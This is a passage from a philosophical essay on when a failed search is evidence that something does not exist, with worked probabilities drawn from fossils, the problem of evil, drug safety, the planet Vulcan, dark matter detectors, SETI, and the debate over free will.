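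So for Caplan and Sapolsky, it matters less how many studies have failed to find free will than whether any of them could have found it.

### Gaps in the fossil record

Sober's main example is the search for fossils of animals intermediate between two living species. If the two species have a common ancestor and evolution is gradual, such animals must once have lived. If the species have separate origins, an intermediate may still have lived, with some probability *q*. Let *a* be the chance that palaeontologists find a fossil of an intermediate if one lived, and assume *a* is the same on both hypotheses. The chance of a find is then *a* if the species share an ancestor and *qa* if they don't. A find therefore favours common ancestry by a factor of 1/*q*, whatever the value of *a*. Failure to find a fossil favours separate ancestry by a factor of (1 − *qa*)/(1 − *a*).

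Fossils form rarely, so *a* is small. With *a* at 0.01 and *q* at 0.5, a find counts 2 to 1 for common ancestry and a gap counts 1.005 to 1 against. A gap in the fossil record is therefore evidence against common ancestry, but very weak evidence, which Sober takes to be the truth behind the slogan. He also notes that a dig that finds no intermediate seldom finds nothing at all. If it turns up other fossils, palaeontologists should use the full description of what they found, which could favour either hypothesis.

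In *Fossils, Fishnets, Fine-tuning…and Flaws in Elliott Sober's Defense of Common Ancestry*, Nunley accepts common ancestry but rejects Sober's defence of it. One objection is that Sober does not address the most serious challenge from the fossil record, particularly to the view that evolution is gradual. The objection has some merit, because comparing one find with one gap ignores how many gaps there are. On the numbers above, about 138 independent gaps would cancel the evidence from one find. But the gaps are probably not independent. Many have the same causes, such as soft bodies rotting and rock eroding, so further gaps may add as little evidence as further hauls of a coarse net.

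Gaps could also count against gradual evolution rather than common ancestry. Sober must assume gradualism as well as common ancestry to derive that an intermediate must have lived. Some small genetic changes alter a body abruptly, so a biologist could give up strict gradualism and keep the common ancestor. This would not help Sober, who set out to defend the gradual version, and Nunley's objection is strongest against that version.

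Nunley also calls Sober's general way of comparing finds with failures flawed and seemingly inconsistent. Whether a find and a failure differ in strength depends on how strength is measured. Sober divides one likelihood by the other. Subtracting them would give *d* − *f* for a find and (1 − *f*) − (1 − *d*) for a failure, which are equal, so the difference in strength would vanish. But a person who wants to know how far to change their mind needs the ratio, and a find can consistently be strong evidence while a failure is weak evidence, for the reason already given. The criticism would succeed against a claim that finds always outweigh failures. If palaeontologists had a 90 per cent chance of finding any intermediate that lived, then with *q* at 0.5 a gap would count 5.5 to 1 and a find only 2 to 1, as with the nervous dog.

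### Whether a failed search is objective evidence

If Sober is right about what statisticians mean by the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", the slogan is false. Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, suggests a better reading, on which they may mean that a failed search is not objective evidence. Evidence is objective, in this sense, to the extent that investigators agree on its likelihood ratio.

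Suppose an expedition completes its planned dig and finds no fossil of a particular intermediate animal. (If it had never reached the site, its failure to find one would not be evidence either way.) If the animal never lived, finding nothing is practically certain. If it did live, the probability of finding nothing depends on its habits and predators, whether any bodies fossilised, and whether the fossils ended up where the expedition dug. Palaeontologists can disagree about all of this. They will agree that the failure is some evidence that the animal never lived, but one may conclude that it probably didn't and another that nobody has looked nearly hard enough.

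A find does not have this problem. Nobody can dig up a fossil of an animal that never lived, so *f* is zero, and *d*/*f* is unlimited as long as *d* is above zero. Palaeontologists who disagree about *d* will therefore still agree that a find settles the matter, if they trust the identification. They can also largely agree on how strongly it supports common ancestry, because the chances of fossilisation and discovery cancel out.

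Strevens finds it awkward that, on this reading, no amount of fruitless searching is scientific evidence against an existence claim unless the searchers have looked everywhere, as McGuire and colleagues did for sixteen-clue Sudoku puzzles. He says he is interpreting the statisticians, not defending them, and that their view may go a little too far.

It does go too far, because investigators can agree on a range without agreeing on a number. If the most cautious investigator puts *d* at 0.5 and the most confident puts it at 0.9, with no false alarms, the failed search counts between 2 to 1 and 10 to 1 against the thing's existence, and everybody accepts at least 2 to 1. Investigators can sometimes narrow the range by hiding objects and counting how many the searchers find. Strevens's reading fits best when nobody can give even a rough lower limit for *d*.

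### Seeing no reason for suffering

Philosophers of religion have argued for decades about a search with an unknown *d*. William Rowe held that a good God would permit terrible suffering, such as that of a fawn dying in a forest fire, only if it were necessary for some greater good. After reflecting at length on particular cases, he could see no good that would justify them, and he inferred that for some of them no such good exists. Philosophers call this a "noseeum" inference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism*, the name comes from insects in the American Midwest so small that campers never seem to find them in the tent, even when they know the insects are there.

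In 1984, Stephen Wykstra replied to Rowe with a condition similar to Morris's condition for denial. Someone who sees no reason is entitled to say that there appears to be none only if they can reasonably believe that they would probably see one if it existed. Perrine quotes and defends this condition in *On An Epistemic Cornerstone of Skeptical Theism*. Wykstra compares Rowe to a doctor who looks at a needle and sees no virus on it. He also argued that nobody can reasonably expect to see God's reasons. Rowe rejected this claim but did not contest the condition. *Evidential Arguments from Evil* calls this question of "seeability" the crucial issue.

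Perrine restates the condition with probabilities. He treats believing something as giving it a probability of at least 0.99, and asks what evidence could raise a probability of 0.5 or lower to that level. He concludes that a person may regard seeing no reason as evidence this strong only if they are justified in thinking that, if there were a reason, the chance of not seeing it would be below 0.5, which means *d* would be above 0.5.

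That is a minimum, and a *d* of 0.51 would be far too low for Rowe. Raising a probability from 0.5 to 0.99 takes a likelihood ratio of 99. With no false alarms, a failed search has that ratio only if *d* is about 0.99, so Rowe would have to be almost sure that he would have noticed God's reason if there were one.

Justin McBrayer objects that Wykstra's condition rules out too much good evidence. As Wykstra and Perrine report the objection in *Foundations of Skeptical Theism*, the condition requires evidence that would have been different if the conclusion were false, and ordinary inductive evidence often fails this test. Suppose you see a friend post a letter and infer that it will arrive. If it were going to get lost, you would still have seen your friend post it. Wykstra and Perrine defend the condition in terms of conditional probabilities. Say there was an even chance that your friend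 would forget to post the letter, and 99 per cent of posted letters arrive. If the letter never arrives, it is nearly certain that your friend forgot, and the probability that it was posted is only about 0.01. Seeing your friend post it is therefore excellent evidence that it will arrive, and easily passes Perrine's test.

Wykstra's condition rightly limits strong conclusions, but Rowe's observation is still some evidence. If *d* is 0.1, seeing no reason lowers the probability that there is one from 0.5 to about 0.47. Adding further cases of suffering may not lower it much more, because the same human minds examine every case and may be unable to see any such reason. Because Rowe asserts that there is no reason, he needs grounds for a high *d*. A critic who says only that Rowe has not shown this needs no estimate of *d*, but one who claims that God's reasons would be hidden from us must support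 that claim.

### When nothing has happened yet

Doctors often have to interpret a count of zero. A new drug may have harmed nobody so far, but they want to know how often it could cause harm without anyone having seen a case. Suppose each patient independently has a probability *p* of a bad reaction. The chance that none of *n* patients reacts is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives approximately

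*p* = 3/*n*.

If the true rate of reactions were higher than 3/*n*, the chance of seeing none in *n* patients would be less than 5 per cent. Statisticians call 3/*n* the upper 95 per cent confidence limit. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule for more than 30 patients and urge surgeons to remember it when colleagues report no complications.

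Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss dyes that radiologists give patients before a scan. The old dye causes a serious reaction in about 15 patients in 10,000. A report on a new dye describes 167 patients and no reactions. The rule gives an upper limit of 3/167, or 1.8 per cent, so it can't exclude the possibility that the new dye is twelve times as dangerous as the old one. Even if the two were equally dangerous, there would be about a 78 per cent chance that none of the 167 patients had a reaction.

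The upper limit of 1.8 per cent does not account for what doctors knew beforehand. Winkler and colleagues suggest a prior with an average risk equal to the old dye's and a 95 per cent chance that the risk is less than five times as high. With this prior, the upper limit after the 167 patients is 0.11 per cent. But the prior they chose is optimistic, because it gives about an 80 per cent chance, before any patient has had the new dye, that the new dye is more than fifteen times safer than the old one. Other priors of the same family with the same average still give limits below 0.4 per cent, so their general point holds.

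They also show that a cautious-looking limit can mislead. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule puts the false-positive rate at no more than 3/13,000. At that rate, and with a prevalence of one in 250,000, the probability that Casey had the disorder was about 2 per cent. With their best estimate of the false-positive rate, one in 14,000, it was about 5 per cent. A doctor who assumed the highest plausible false-positive rate in order to be careful would therefore have underestimated the chance that she was ill.

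The rule puts an upper limit on how common a thing is, but it never shows that there are none. If a naturalist checks 3,000 swans at random and sees no black ones, the limit is one in 1,000, so a population of a million could still include 1,000 black swans. The rule also assumes that the observer would recognise every case. If doctors record only a fraction *d* of the reactions, the limit becomes 3/(*nd*), which is twice as high when they record half.

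### How people judge arguments from ignorance

Scientists routinely argue that a drug is safe because nobody has found side effects. Textbooks on reasoning usually list this form of argument, the "argument from ignorance", as a fallacy. Their stock example is that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't. *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2004) concludes that the textbook examples are merely weak arguments, and that others of the same form can be strong. In its first experiment, people found an argument more convincing when it cited 50 studies than when it cited one.

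Hahn and colleagues then ran two more experiments at Cardiff University. In the first, 73 people read short dialogues on four subjects, such as whether privatising public transport is beneficial. One speaker already leaned towards a conclusion, and the other offered evidence for it. The experimenters varied whether the conclusion was positive or negative, how firmly the first speaker believed it, and how reliable the source was, for example a research body or a television interview with passers-by. For every version, each participant rated from 0 to 10 how convinced the first speaker should now be.

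Source reliability made by far the largest difference, with average ratings of 5.58 for good sources and 3.21 for poor ones. Positive arguments scored slightly higher than negative ones (4.53 against 4.27), and arguments scored slightly higher when the prior belief was firmer (4.47 against 4.32). All three differences were statistically significant and in the direction that probability theory predicts. However, the experiment does not closely test how people treat failed searches, because the source in the negative version of the transport dialogue argued that privatisation is not beneficial, rather than reporting that a search for benefits had found none.

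The second experiment came closer. Hahn and colleagues wondered whether the real fallacy was to infer that something exists from the lack of evidence against it, as in the ghost example. Their counterexample is a staff picnic whose organiser says that Smith "hasn't said that he's not coming". This is weak evidence that he is coming if nobody has replied, but strong evidence if everybody has. The strength of such evidence depends on how complete the record is, or, in the terms used above, on the chance that the matter would have been recorded.

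The 72 students in this experiment judged arguments based on a library catalogue, hospital notes, a newspaper archive and a train timetable. Each record had four arguments, which relied on a statement that something was true, a statement that it was false, the absence of a statement that it was true, or the absence of a statement that it was false. Each student saw one argument per record, a different kind each time, because all four together were confusing to read.

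Students found a record's silence less convincing than a positive statement, but not worthless. Arguments of the ghost type, which infer that something exists because no record denies it, averaged 3.36 out of 10. The researchers report that this is significantly above zero, but that is weak evidence on a scale with no negative values. The differences between records are more informative. With the library catalogue, students gave 6.16 to the inference that a book was on the shelf because the catalogue did not list it as missing, and only 4.0 to the inference that it was missing because the catalogue did not list it as on the shelf. With the newspaper archive, which might or might not have mentioned a secret treaty, the two inferences did not differ significantly. With the other two records, students rated the ghost type lower than the opposite inference. So the students did not treat an argument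 from ignorance as bad because of its form alone. Completeness is a plausible explanation for the differences, but the evidence for it is indirect, because the researchers did not report asking students how complete they thought each record was.

Some philosophers say that the ghost argument is a fallacy because it shifts the burden of proof onto the sceptic. Hahn and colleagues reply that this doesn't explain why the argument is bad. If the lack of a disproof were a good reason to believe in ghosts, the believer would have met the burden by citing it, so a critic first has to show that it is a bad reason. The critic can point out that nobody knows how to disprove ghosts, so the lack of a disproof is about equally probable whether or not they exist. A believer can use the same reasoning against a sceptic who relies on ghost detectors that would probably miss a ghost.

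## Checking what the instruments could have detected

The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" comes from a quarrel among geologists in the 1890s over erratics, boulders that do not match the rock around them. Most of the geologists thought that glaciers had carried them. Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, recounts that in 1894 Henry Howorth proposed that some English erratics were anchors left by Danish pirates. If a huge glacier had brought them, Howorth asked, where was its terminal moraine, the heap of debris that a glacier leaves where it stops? Thomas Sheppard replied in *The Glacialists' Magazine* that geologists already had a possible moraine, and that there could have been an ice sheet even without one. He quoted the slogan as a remark by the geologist Dugald Bell. Goranson (2010), in *"absence of evidence is not evidence of absence"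 (antedated to 1895)*, dates Sheppard's article to December 1895, and Brewer knows of no earlier use of the phrase.

Two years later Bell himself argued from missing evidence. Some geologists believed the sea had once covered much of Scotland and floating ice had dropped the erratics as it melted. Bell thought glaciers had moved across dry land. He wrote that such a sea "should have left traces of itself in innumerable localities all over the country", and that where one kind of trace was missing, others would turn up. He attributed the few reported traces to other causes, and rejected the suggestion that later glaciers had scraped the rest away.

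The two arguments are consistent, although Brewer says that Bell violated his own slogan. A glacier may leave no moraine that survives, while a sea over a whole country would leave traces in so many places that geologists could hardly miss them all. The weak point in Bell's argument about the sea is that he judged the probability of detection from general knowledge of what seas do. Investigators can often measure this probability by trying their method on things they know are there.

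### The planet inside Mercury's orbit

Nineteenth-century astronomers suspected that an unseen planet, which they called Vulcan, circled the Sun inside Mercury's orbit, because that orbit was turning slightly faster than the pull of the known planets could explain. The Sun's glare hides anything so close to it, so astronomers looked during total eclipses. C. D. Perrine searched at the eclipses of 1901, 1905 and 1908 and found nothing.

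In *Search for Intramercurial Bodies*, Campbell and Trumpler (1923) describe a further search using photographs of the eclipse of 21 September 1922. Campbell's expedition had taken them at Wallal, Western Australia, to test Einstein's prediction that the Sun bends starlight. Trumpler stacked two of the eclipse plates with a plate of the same stars taken from Tahiti in May, when the Sun was elsewhere in the sky. He examined one eclipse plate under a microscope and checked for each speck on the other two plates by changing the focus. A flaw in the emulsion would appear on only one plate, a star on all three, and a planet near the Sun on only the two eclipse plates. He found no such planet.

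Campbell and Trumpler used the stars on the plate to check what the search could have missed. Astronomers measure brightness in magnitudes, which are higher for fainter objects, and the faintest stars visible to the naked eye are of about magnitude 6. The faintest star on the plate was of magnitude 10.2, but the two astronomers claimed to have excluded planets only down to magnitude 9.5, which is about 25 times fainter than the naked eye can see. They could see about 550 stars on the plate, while an average area of the same size in that part of the sky should contain 830 brighter than magnitude 10.0. They thought the area might have fewer stars than average, but they accepted that the search might be incomplete between magnitudes 9.5 and 10.2.

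They also noted that the photographs might not show a planet in the denser part of the corona, the Sun's glowing outer atmosphere, or one that moved enough during the one-minute exposure to smear its image. A planet at half Mercury's distance from the Sun would move by at most 7 arcseconds (about one five-hundredth of a degree) in that time. They judged that it would still leave a visible trail if it was brighter than magnitude 8.5.

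Their statement that a brighter planet "could hardly have escaped detection" was the observer's impression, because Trumpler did not test how many faint dots he could find after adding them to a plate. Even so, a reader can tell which planets the search left possible. The explanation that the corona hid Vulcan also becomes less plausible with each eclipse searched. If a bright planet had a one-in-ten chance of being hidden at any given eclipse, and its positions at the four eclipses were independent, the chance that the corona hid it every time would be one in 10,000.

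By 1922 astronomers also had a reason unrelated to the search to think Vulcan less likely. Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for Mercury's motion without such a planet.

### Species that nobody has seen for years

Biologists can estimate how many animals a survey misses by having two observers survey the same area separately. Suppose one observer finds 40 nests in a marsh, another finds 30, and 24 of these are the same nests. The first observer found 24 of the second's 30, or 80 per cent, and the second found 24 of the first's 40, or 60 per cent. If their chances of missing a nest are independent, both will miss 8 per cent of the nests (0.2 × 0.4). Together they found 46 nests, so there are probably about 50, including four that neither saw. The method overestimates detection if some nests are so well hidden that both observers are likely to miss them.

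Biologists cannot use this method directly on a species that may be extinct, because there are no finds to compare. They have to take a detection rate from years when the species was certainly alive, or from a similar species. The slender-billed curlew, a wading bird that wintered around the Mediterranean, is a recent case. The last undisputed sighting was in Morocco in 1995. In 2024 the ornithologist Graeme Buchanan and colleagues used the record of sightings, the amount of searching and the threats to the bird to estimate a 96 per cent probability that it was extinct. The International Union for Conservation of Nature, which keeps the world's main list of threatened species, declared it extinct in October 2025.

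A bird survey's chance of detecting a species is the product of several probabilities. Suppose surveyors visit half of a bird's habitat, have a 0.6 chance of seeing it where it is present, and recognise it 80 per cent of the time when they see it. The survey would then have a 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.24 chance of finding the bird. Recognition matters for this curlew because it looks much like its more common relatives. Conservationists also have reason to wait for stronger evidence because a mistaken declaration of extinction can end a species' protection.

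A detection rate from known cases can mislead if the missing case is different. Palaeontologists believed that the coelacanth, a large fish, had died out in the Cretaceous period, which ended 66 million years ago, because they had found no later fossils. In 1938 somebody caught a living one off South Africa. Living coelacanths shelter on steep undersea slopes, where a dead fish has little chance of becoming a fossil that anyone can reach. The many older fossils had made it natural to expect younger ones if the fish had survived, but those fossils showed only how easily palaeontologists could detect coelacanths that lived in other places.

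Brewer cites the coelacanth as a case where scientists should not have inferred absence. They should have been less confident, but inferring extinction from a long gap in the fossil record has been more reliable than this famous exception suggests. Trilobites, for example, also disappeared from the record, and nobody has found a living one.

### Dark matter particles

Physicists searching for dark matter go further than Trumpler did by planting false signals and checking whether their colleagues find them. Dark matter is the unseen material that most astronomers think makes up most of the matter in the universe. They infer it from its gravitational effects, such as how galaxies move. In *Hunting dark matter*, Kahlhoefer, von Krosigk and colleagues (2026) review attempts since the 1980s to detect dark matter particles directly, and report that nobody has conclusively found any.

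LUX-ZEPLIN, or LZ, is one of the most sensitive dark matter detectors. It contains seven tonnes of liquid xenon and sits nearly a mile underground in South Dakota, where the rock shields it from cosmic rays. If a dark matter particle hit a xenon nucleus, the nucleus would recoil, giving off a flash of light and freeing some electrons. The electrons would drift upwards and produce a second flash in a layer of gas. Physicists work out the depth of a collision from the delay between the flashes, and its energy from their brightness.

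A light particle cannot push a heavy nucleus very hard. If the particle has mass *m* and speed *v*, and the nucleus has mass *M*, the greatest energy it can give the nucleus is

*E* = 2*μ*²*v*²/*M*, where *μ* = *mM*/(*m* + *M*).

Physicists measure such masses in GeV, and a proton's mass is slightly less than 1 GeV. Under the usual assumptions about the Galaxy, the fastest dark matter particles pass the Earth at about 800 kilometres per second. At that speed a 5 GeV particle could give a xenon nucleus at most about 2.7 keV of energy, a 3 GeV particle about 1 keV, and a 1 GeV particle about 0.1 keV.

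In *Searches for Light Dark Matter and Evidence of Coherent Elastic Neutrino-Nucleus Scattering*, Akerib, Al Musalhi and colleagues (2025) used the LZ detector to look for recoils of roughly 1 to 6 keV, and so searched for particles of 3 to 9 GeV. They found no significant sign of them. This result is almost no evidence against ordinary 1 GeV particles, because the detector could not have registered their collisions.

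The result also depends on how strongly the particles interact with matter. As with drugs that have harmed nobody so far, a search that finds no recoils excludes, at the 95 per cent level, any strength at which particles of a given mass would have produced three or more on average. Particles that interact a hundred times more weakly than the strength that gives three would produce 0.03 recoils on average, and the search would have a 97 per cent chance of seeing none. Physicists therefore publish a limit on the interaction strength for each mass, and particles that interact more weakly than the limit remain possible. The limits also depend on how much dark matter there is near the Sun. Kahlhoefer and colleagues say that a reasonable range is 0.3 to 0.6 GeV per cubic centimetre, and that many experimenters use 0.3 so that others can compare their results. If the true figure is 0.6, limits calculated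 with 0.3 should be half as high.

Akerib and colleagues measured how the detector responds to collisions by firing neutrons of known energy into the xenon, which gave the nuclei recoils of up to 74 keV. They also added artificial events to the data, made by combining real flashes from calibration runs, and hid the number of these events from the analysts. Only one turned out to lie within the energy range and the part of the detector that they were searching, and it had passed all the analysts' tests. In a talk about an earlier LZ search, Cottle (2025) reported that seven of eight artificial events had passed.

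Eight planted events are too few to measure the detection probability precisely. Even if the analysts' tests rejected half of all real signals, at least seven of the eight would pass about 3.5 per cent of the time. The planted events mainly guard against bias, because analysts who know that a promising event may be fake have less reason to adjust their tests to keep it or throw it out. The estimate of what the detector misses comes mostly from the calibration runs and simulations.

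Solar neutrinos provided a further check, because some of them make xenon nuclei recoil almost exactly as a 5.5 GeV dark matter particle would. Akerib and colleagues counted 19 events and expected between six and seven of them to be chance pairings of unrelated flashes. Solar neutrinos could account for the other 12 or so, which is consistent with the team's prediction of 20.6, give or take seven to nine. The experimenters had therefore detected a faint natural signal very like the one they were looking for, which makes their failure to find dark matter in the same data more informative. The neutrinos also make future searches harder, because they could hide a weak dark matter signal.

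In September 2026 the LZ collaboration (2026) reported a search that extended to recoils of about 270 keV, because some theories predict more energetic collisions than the usual theories do. They found one event, at 248 keV, in a region where they expected very little background. According to *Interpreting the High-Recoil LUX-ZEPLIN Event with Bino-/Singlino-like and Higgsino Dark Matter* (2026), the chance of detecting a recoil in this search falls to half near 5.4 keV at the lower end and 269.9 keV at the upper end. The search for light dark matter had stopped at about 6 keV, so it would have excluded an event like this one.

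The event is not a discovery. If the physicists consider only the best-fitting model, background alone would produce a signal this strong in about one in 3,000 searches. But they tested many models, which gave chance more opportunities, and allowing for this raises the figure to about one in 200. SLAC's *LZ sees surprising result in search for dark matter* (2026) quotes the project's spokesperson, Rick Gaitskell, as saying "We are not claiming to have seen dark matter."

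Another group, which runs the DAMA/LIBRA detector, has reported for over two decades a yearly rise and fall in its count that dark matter could cause as the Earth circles the Sun. Kahlhoefer and colleagues note that, under most of the usual assumptions about how dark matter interacts with ordinary matter, this signal conflicts with the failure of many other sensitive searches. Those assumptions matter because the detectors contain different materials. A failed search with xenon counts against a signal in DAMA's sodium iodide crystals only if the particles would also have shown up in xenon. A defender of the signal can propose an interaction that xenon detectors would miss, but must then specify it so that others can work out its consequences.

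### Radio signals from other civilisations

Astronomers have listened for alien radio signals since about 1960 without finding any. Some writers, including the physicist Frank Tipler, have cited this failure as a reason to stop looking. Wright, Kanodia and Lubar (2018), in *How Much SETI Has Been Done?*, calculated how much searching the astronomers had actually done. (SETI stands for the search for extraterrestrial intelligence.)

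They treated the possible signals as a space with eight dimensions: three for the transmitter's position and one each for the sensitivity needed to detect the signal, its frequency, its width in frequency, how often it repeats and its polarisation (the direction in which the waves vibrate). They limited the space to, for example, distances up to 10 kiloparsecs, about as far as the centre of the Galaxy, frequencies from 10 megahertz to 115 gigahertz, and signals that repeat at least once a year. They then calculated how much of this space each of the larger surveys had covered and added the results, which came to 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ of the whole. If the space were the Earth's oceans, astronomers would have examined about 8,000 litres, roughly the volume of a large hot tub.

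The figure depends heavily on the boundaries, some of which Wright and colleagues call somewhat arbitrary. Jill Tarter and colleagues made a similar estimate in 2010 with nine dimensions. According to *The radio search for technosignatures in the decade 2020-2030* (2019), their answer ranged from 5 × 10⁻²⁶ to 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁸, depending on whether a transmitter lasts for 100 years or 3 billion. As a share of the oceans, that is between about a drop of water and 2,100 litres. The fraction is tiny in all these estimates, but no single figure is reliable.

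The fraction of the space that astronomers have searched is also different from the detection probability, unless there is only one signal and it is equally likely to be anywhere in the space. If many signals were scattered evenly through the space, there would have to be about 10¹⁷, or about a million for every star in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, for an even chance that someone would have found one by 2018. But the space includes the emptiness between stars, and anyone who expects transmitters to be near stars, or at frequencies that astronomers would think of trying, should consider past searches more likely to have succeeded. On the other hand, Wright and colleagues assume that the software would have recognised some signals that it might have missed, so they describe their estimate as probably "quite generous". They recommend that astronomers inject artificial signals of many kinds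 into the data and count how many the software recovers.

A search can cover almost none of the large space and still settle a narrower question. In one survey for the Breakthrough Listen project, astronomers observed 692 stars between 1.1 and 1.9 gigahertz and found nothing. According to Wright and colleagues, the survey completely covered continuous signals that were narrow in frequency, arrived during the observations, and were at least as strong as those from a transmitter broadcasting 5.2 × 10¹² watts in all directions. But it could not exclude a network of one-megawatt transmitters spread through space about a light year apart. The failure to find anything is therefore a reason to deny that signals of the first kind were present, but not a reason to deny that such a network exists.

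Wright and colleagues defend weak limits with an anecdote about the first experiment to look for neutrinos from the Sun. The experiment was far too insensitive to detect the expected number, and a reviewer compared it to standing on a mountain, reaching for the Moon and concluding that the Moon was more than eight feet away. They reply that early humans may well have tried this and would have learned something about the cosmos. They are right that excluding the nearest possibilities is a start. But anyone who already knew the Moon was much further away would have learned nothing from reaching for it, and a physicist who already expects a signal well below a limit learns nothing from that limit.

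Another argument against alien civilisations does not rely on radio. Michael Hart reasoned in 1975 that a spreading civilisation could reach every star in the Galaxy in a short time compared with the Galaxy's age, so if any existed, they should be here. Wright and colleagues object that this assumes visitors would settle the Earth permanently. People can fly anywhere on Earth within days, yet most places show no obvious sign of them. If the claim is only that there are no alien machines in the Solar System, nobody has searched well enough to know. Hart's argument therefore needs its own estimate of the chance that visitors would have left something people would notice.

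### Whether missing evidence can count when nobody expected to find any

In all these cases, a failed search is strong evidence that something doesn't exist only if the search would probably have found it if it did. Brewer quotes the philosopher Efraim Wallach, who applies this condition to archaeology, as saying that an inference from missing evidence is respectably plausible only if evidence is "highly expected". Wallach thinks archaeologists can often meet the condition because settlements leave many objects that are easy to tell from their surroundings, and those made of stone or pottery survive. An archaeologist who excavates a whole hill and finds no potsherds therefore has good evidence that no town stood there. Finding nothing is much weaker evidence that no hunters ever spent a night there.

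Brewer calls this the Probabilistic View and argues that it leaves out an important use of missing evidence. Brewer's example is the dispute over when plate tectonics, the movement of the large plates that make up the Earth's surface, began. Geologists' answers range from about 4 billion years ago to less than 1 billion. They think some kinds of rock are signs of plate tectonics. Blueschist and certain rocks formed under very high pressure seem to form only where one plate slides beneath another, and ophiolites are pieces of ocean floor that moving plates pushed onto land. Apart from a few older ophiolites, all the examples geologists have found date from about the last billion years. The geologist Robert Stern infers that the present episode of plate tectonics began then.

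Other geologists reply with the slogan. Fewer traces survive from earlier periods, so Brewer doubts that anyone can strongly expect to find evidence from so long ago. On the Probabilistic View, the missing rocks would then count for very little, and geologists might ignore them. Brewer thinks this would be a mistake, because Stern's argument means his opponents have to explain why the rocks are missing. Some have proposed that erosion removed the older blueschist. Others suggest that a hotter Earth destroyed it by recycling its crust faster, or that the plates moved under conditions in which blueschist did not form. Geologists can investigate each of these proposals.

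Brewer concludes that scientists should treat missing evidence as evidence of absence when doing so provides a "scaffold" for such investigations, and calls this the Pragmatic View. Treating missing evidence this way means acting as if the hypothesis were true. Brewer adds that this is no more subjective than the usual Bayesian account, in which a person's probability for a claim measures how inclined they are to act as if it is true.

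The example supports this view less well than Brewer suggests, because Stern argues that the older rocks would have survived. The amounts of the three kinds of rock rise and fall together over time. Stern says they would not do so if erosion had destroyed most of the rocks, because erosion affects each kind differently. He also points out that other signs of plate tectonics survive from an earlier episode, about 1.8 to 2 billion years ago. If evidence survives from before and after the period 1.6 to 1 billion years ago, it should survive from that period too. Brewer notes possible replies, such as that a catastrophe destroyed every kind of evidence equally. But Stern is trying to meet Wallach's condition. On the Probabilistic View, the missing rocks are strong evidence if he succeeds and weak evidence if he fails, however much research they inspire.

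The Pragmatic View also does not favour either side. A geologist could learn just as much by assuming that plate tectonics began early and looking for whatever destroyed the blueschist. Since both hypotheses can be worth acting on for their research value, that value cannot be a reason to believe one of them.

Acting as if a hypothesis were true for the sake of research also differs from being willing to bet on it. A geologist may spend a year on a hypothesis with a probability of 0.2, because the work would be valuable if the hypothesis were true, and still refuse an even bet on it. Sebo's distinction between working hypotheses and the hypotheses the evidence best supports applies here too. The Pragmatic View justifies a working assumption, but a geologist needs Stern's arguments about preservation to justify believing that there was no early plate tectonics.

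Brewer is right, though, that a low detection probability is a poor reason to stop investigating. Suppose geologists initially think there is a 0.3 chance that they would have found old blueschist if plate tectonics had begun early. The missing rock then favours a late start by 1/0.7, or about 1.4 to 1. If they then rule out erosion and the other explanations, the chance might rise to 0.9, and the same missing rock would favour a late start by 10 to 1. Brewer similarly says that missing evidence gets stronger as scientists look for other explanations and fail to find any. They have to take the gap seriously before they know how strong the evidence is. But they could also discover that the rocks had almost no chance of surviving, which would make the gap weaker evidence than they first thought.

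### What each side owes after a failed search

Someone who cites a failed search to deny that a thing exists is also making a claim about the search. They must estimate how likely the search was to find the thing if it existed, or at least give a lower limit, and they should say where that estimate stops applying. Campbell and Trumpler did this in a two-page note, with a magnitude and a short list of exceptions. Until the denier does this, a listener can reasonably answer that the search might have missed the thing, without having to explain how.

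A believer who says that the thing escaped the search is making a further claim and needs to support it with a reason that other people can check. Astronomers could check the suggestion that Vulcan was behind the corona by looking again at the next eclipse. Physicists can test whether dark matter particles are too light for LZ by building detectors that register smaller recoils. The geologists who thought that glaciers had removed the traces of Bell's sea needed to show that glaciers could have done so nearly everywhere. Someone who says that Bigfoot senses cameras and avoids them has also explained the failures, but unless there is another way to test for this ability, nobody else has a reason to accept the explanation.

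The order matters because people often ask believers to explain a failure to detect something before anyone has shown that the failure needs explaining. If Sapolsky cited brain recordings that showed no free choice, he would first have to say what a free choice would have looked like in those recordings and how often they would have detected one. Caplan would not have to explain why the recordings missed it until Sapolsky had done so.

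An explanation for a failed search can be true even if nobody can check it yet. Dark matter particles, for example, may interact too weakly for any detector that physicists know how to build. Saying so gives no new reason to believe in the particles, but failed searches are not evidence against particles that interact so weakly either. Both sides then have to argue from other evidence, such as the motions of galaxies.

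## Testing the claim that people observe their own free will

Caplan says he has already found free will in himself, so he has no failed search to explain. But finding something proves that it exists only if the finder has identified it correctly, and a person who reports observing a free choice could have observed any of three things.

A shopper compares two coats for ten minutes and buys the blue one. A shop assistant can see that the shopper thought about it and that nobody forced the purchase. The shopper can add that both coats seemed possible until the decision. A libertarian about free will further claims that nothing fixed the decision beforehand, including the shopper's upbringing and brain state.

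The assistant's observation can show that the shopper deliberated and wasn't coerced. Many compatibilists call such a choice free, so for them free will is about as easy to observe as rain. But almost nobody denies that people deliberate, so this observation doesn't help Caplan against Sapolsky. The shopper's report is good evidence of how the choice felt, much as the recruit's report is good evidence of pain.

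Showing that nothing determined the choice means proving a negative, and introspection is an adequate search only if it would probably have revealed a determining cause. Ruling out such a cause would not be enough for Caplan, who says that a person whose actions depended on the roll of a die would be a puppet, even if each face produced a different action. So he would also need to observe that his choices are not a matter of chance.

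### Caplan's argument from observation

When Caplan considers his own choices, he notices what he calls "uncaused changes". He says that if an experiment came out one way 1,000 times and another way once, scientists would suspect a fault in the exceptional trial. But people experience their freedom all day long, he argues, so the experience can't be a fluke.

Caplan then argues that introspection is as trustworthy as the senses, because any argument against it would apply equally to them. He concludes that scientists should treat free choices like other observed facts and make their theories fit them. If the principle that every change has a cause conflicts with the observation, they should give up the principle. In his view, anyone who denies free will has to explain why introspection deserves less trust than the senses, and he thinks deniers have excluded it arbitrarily.

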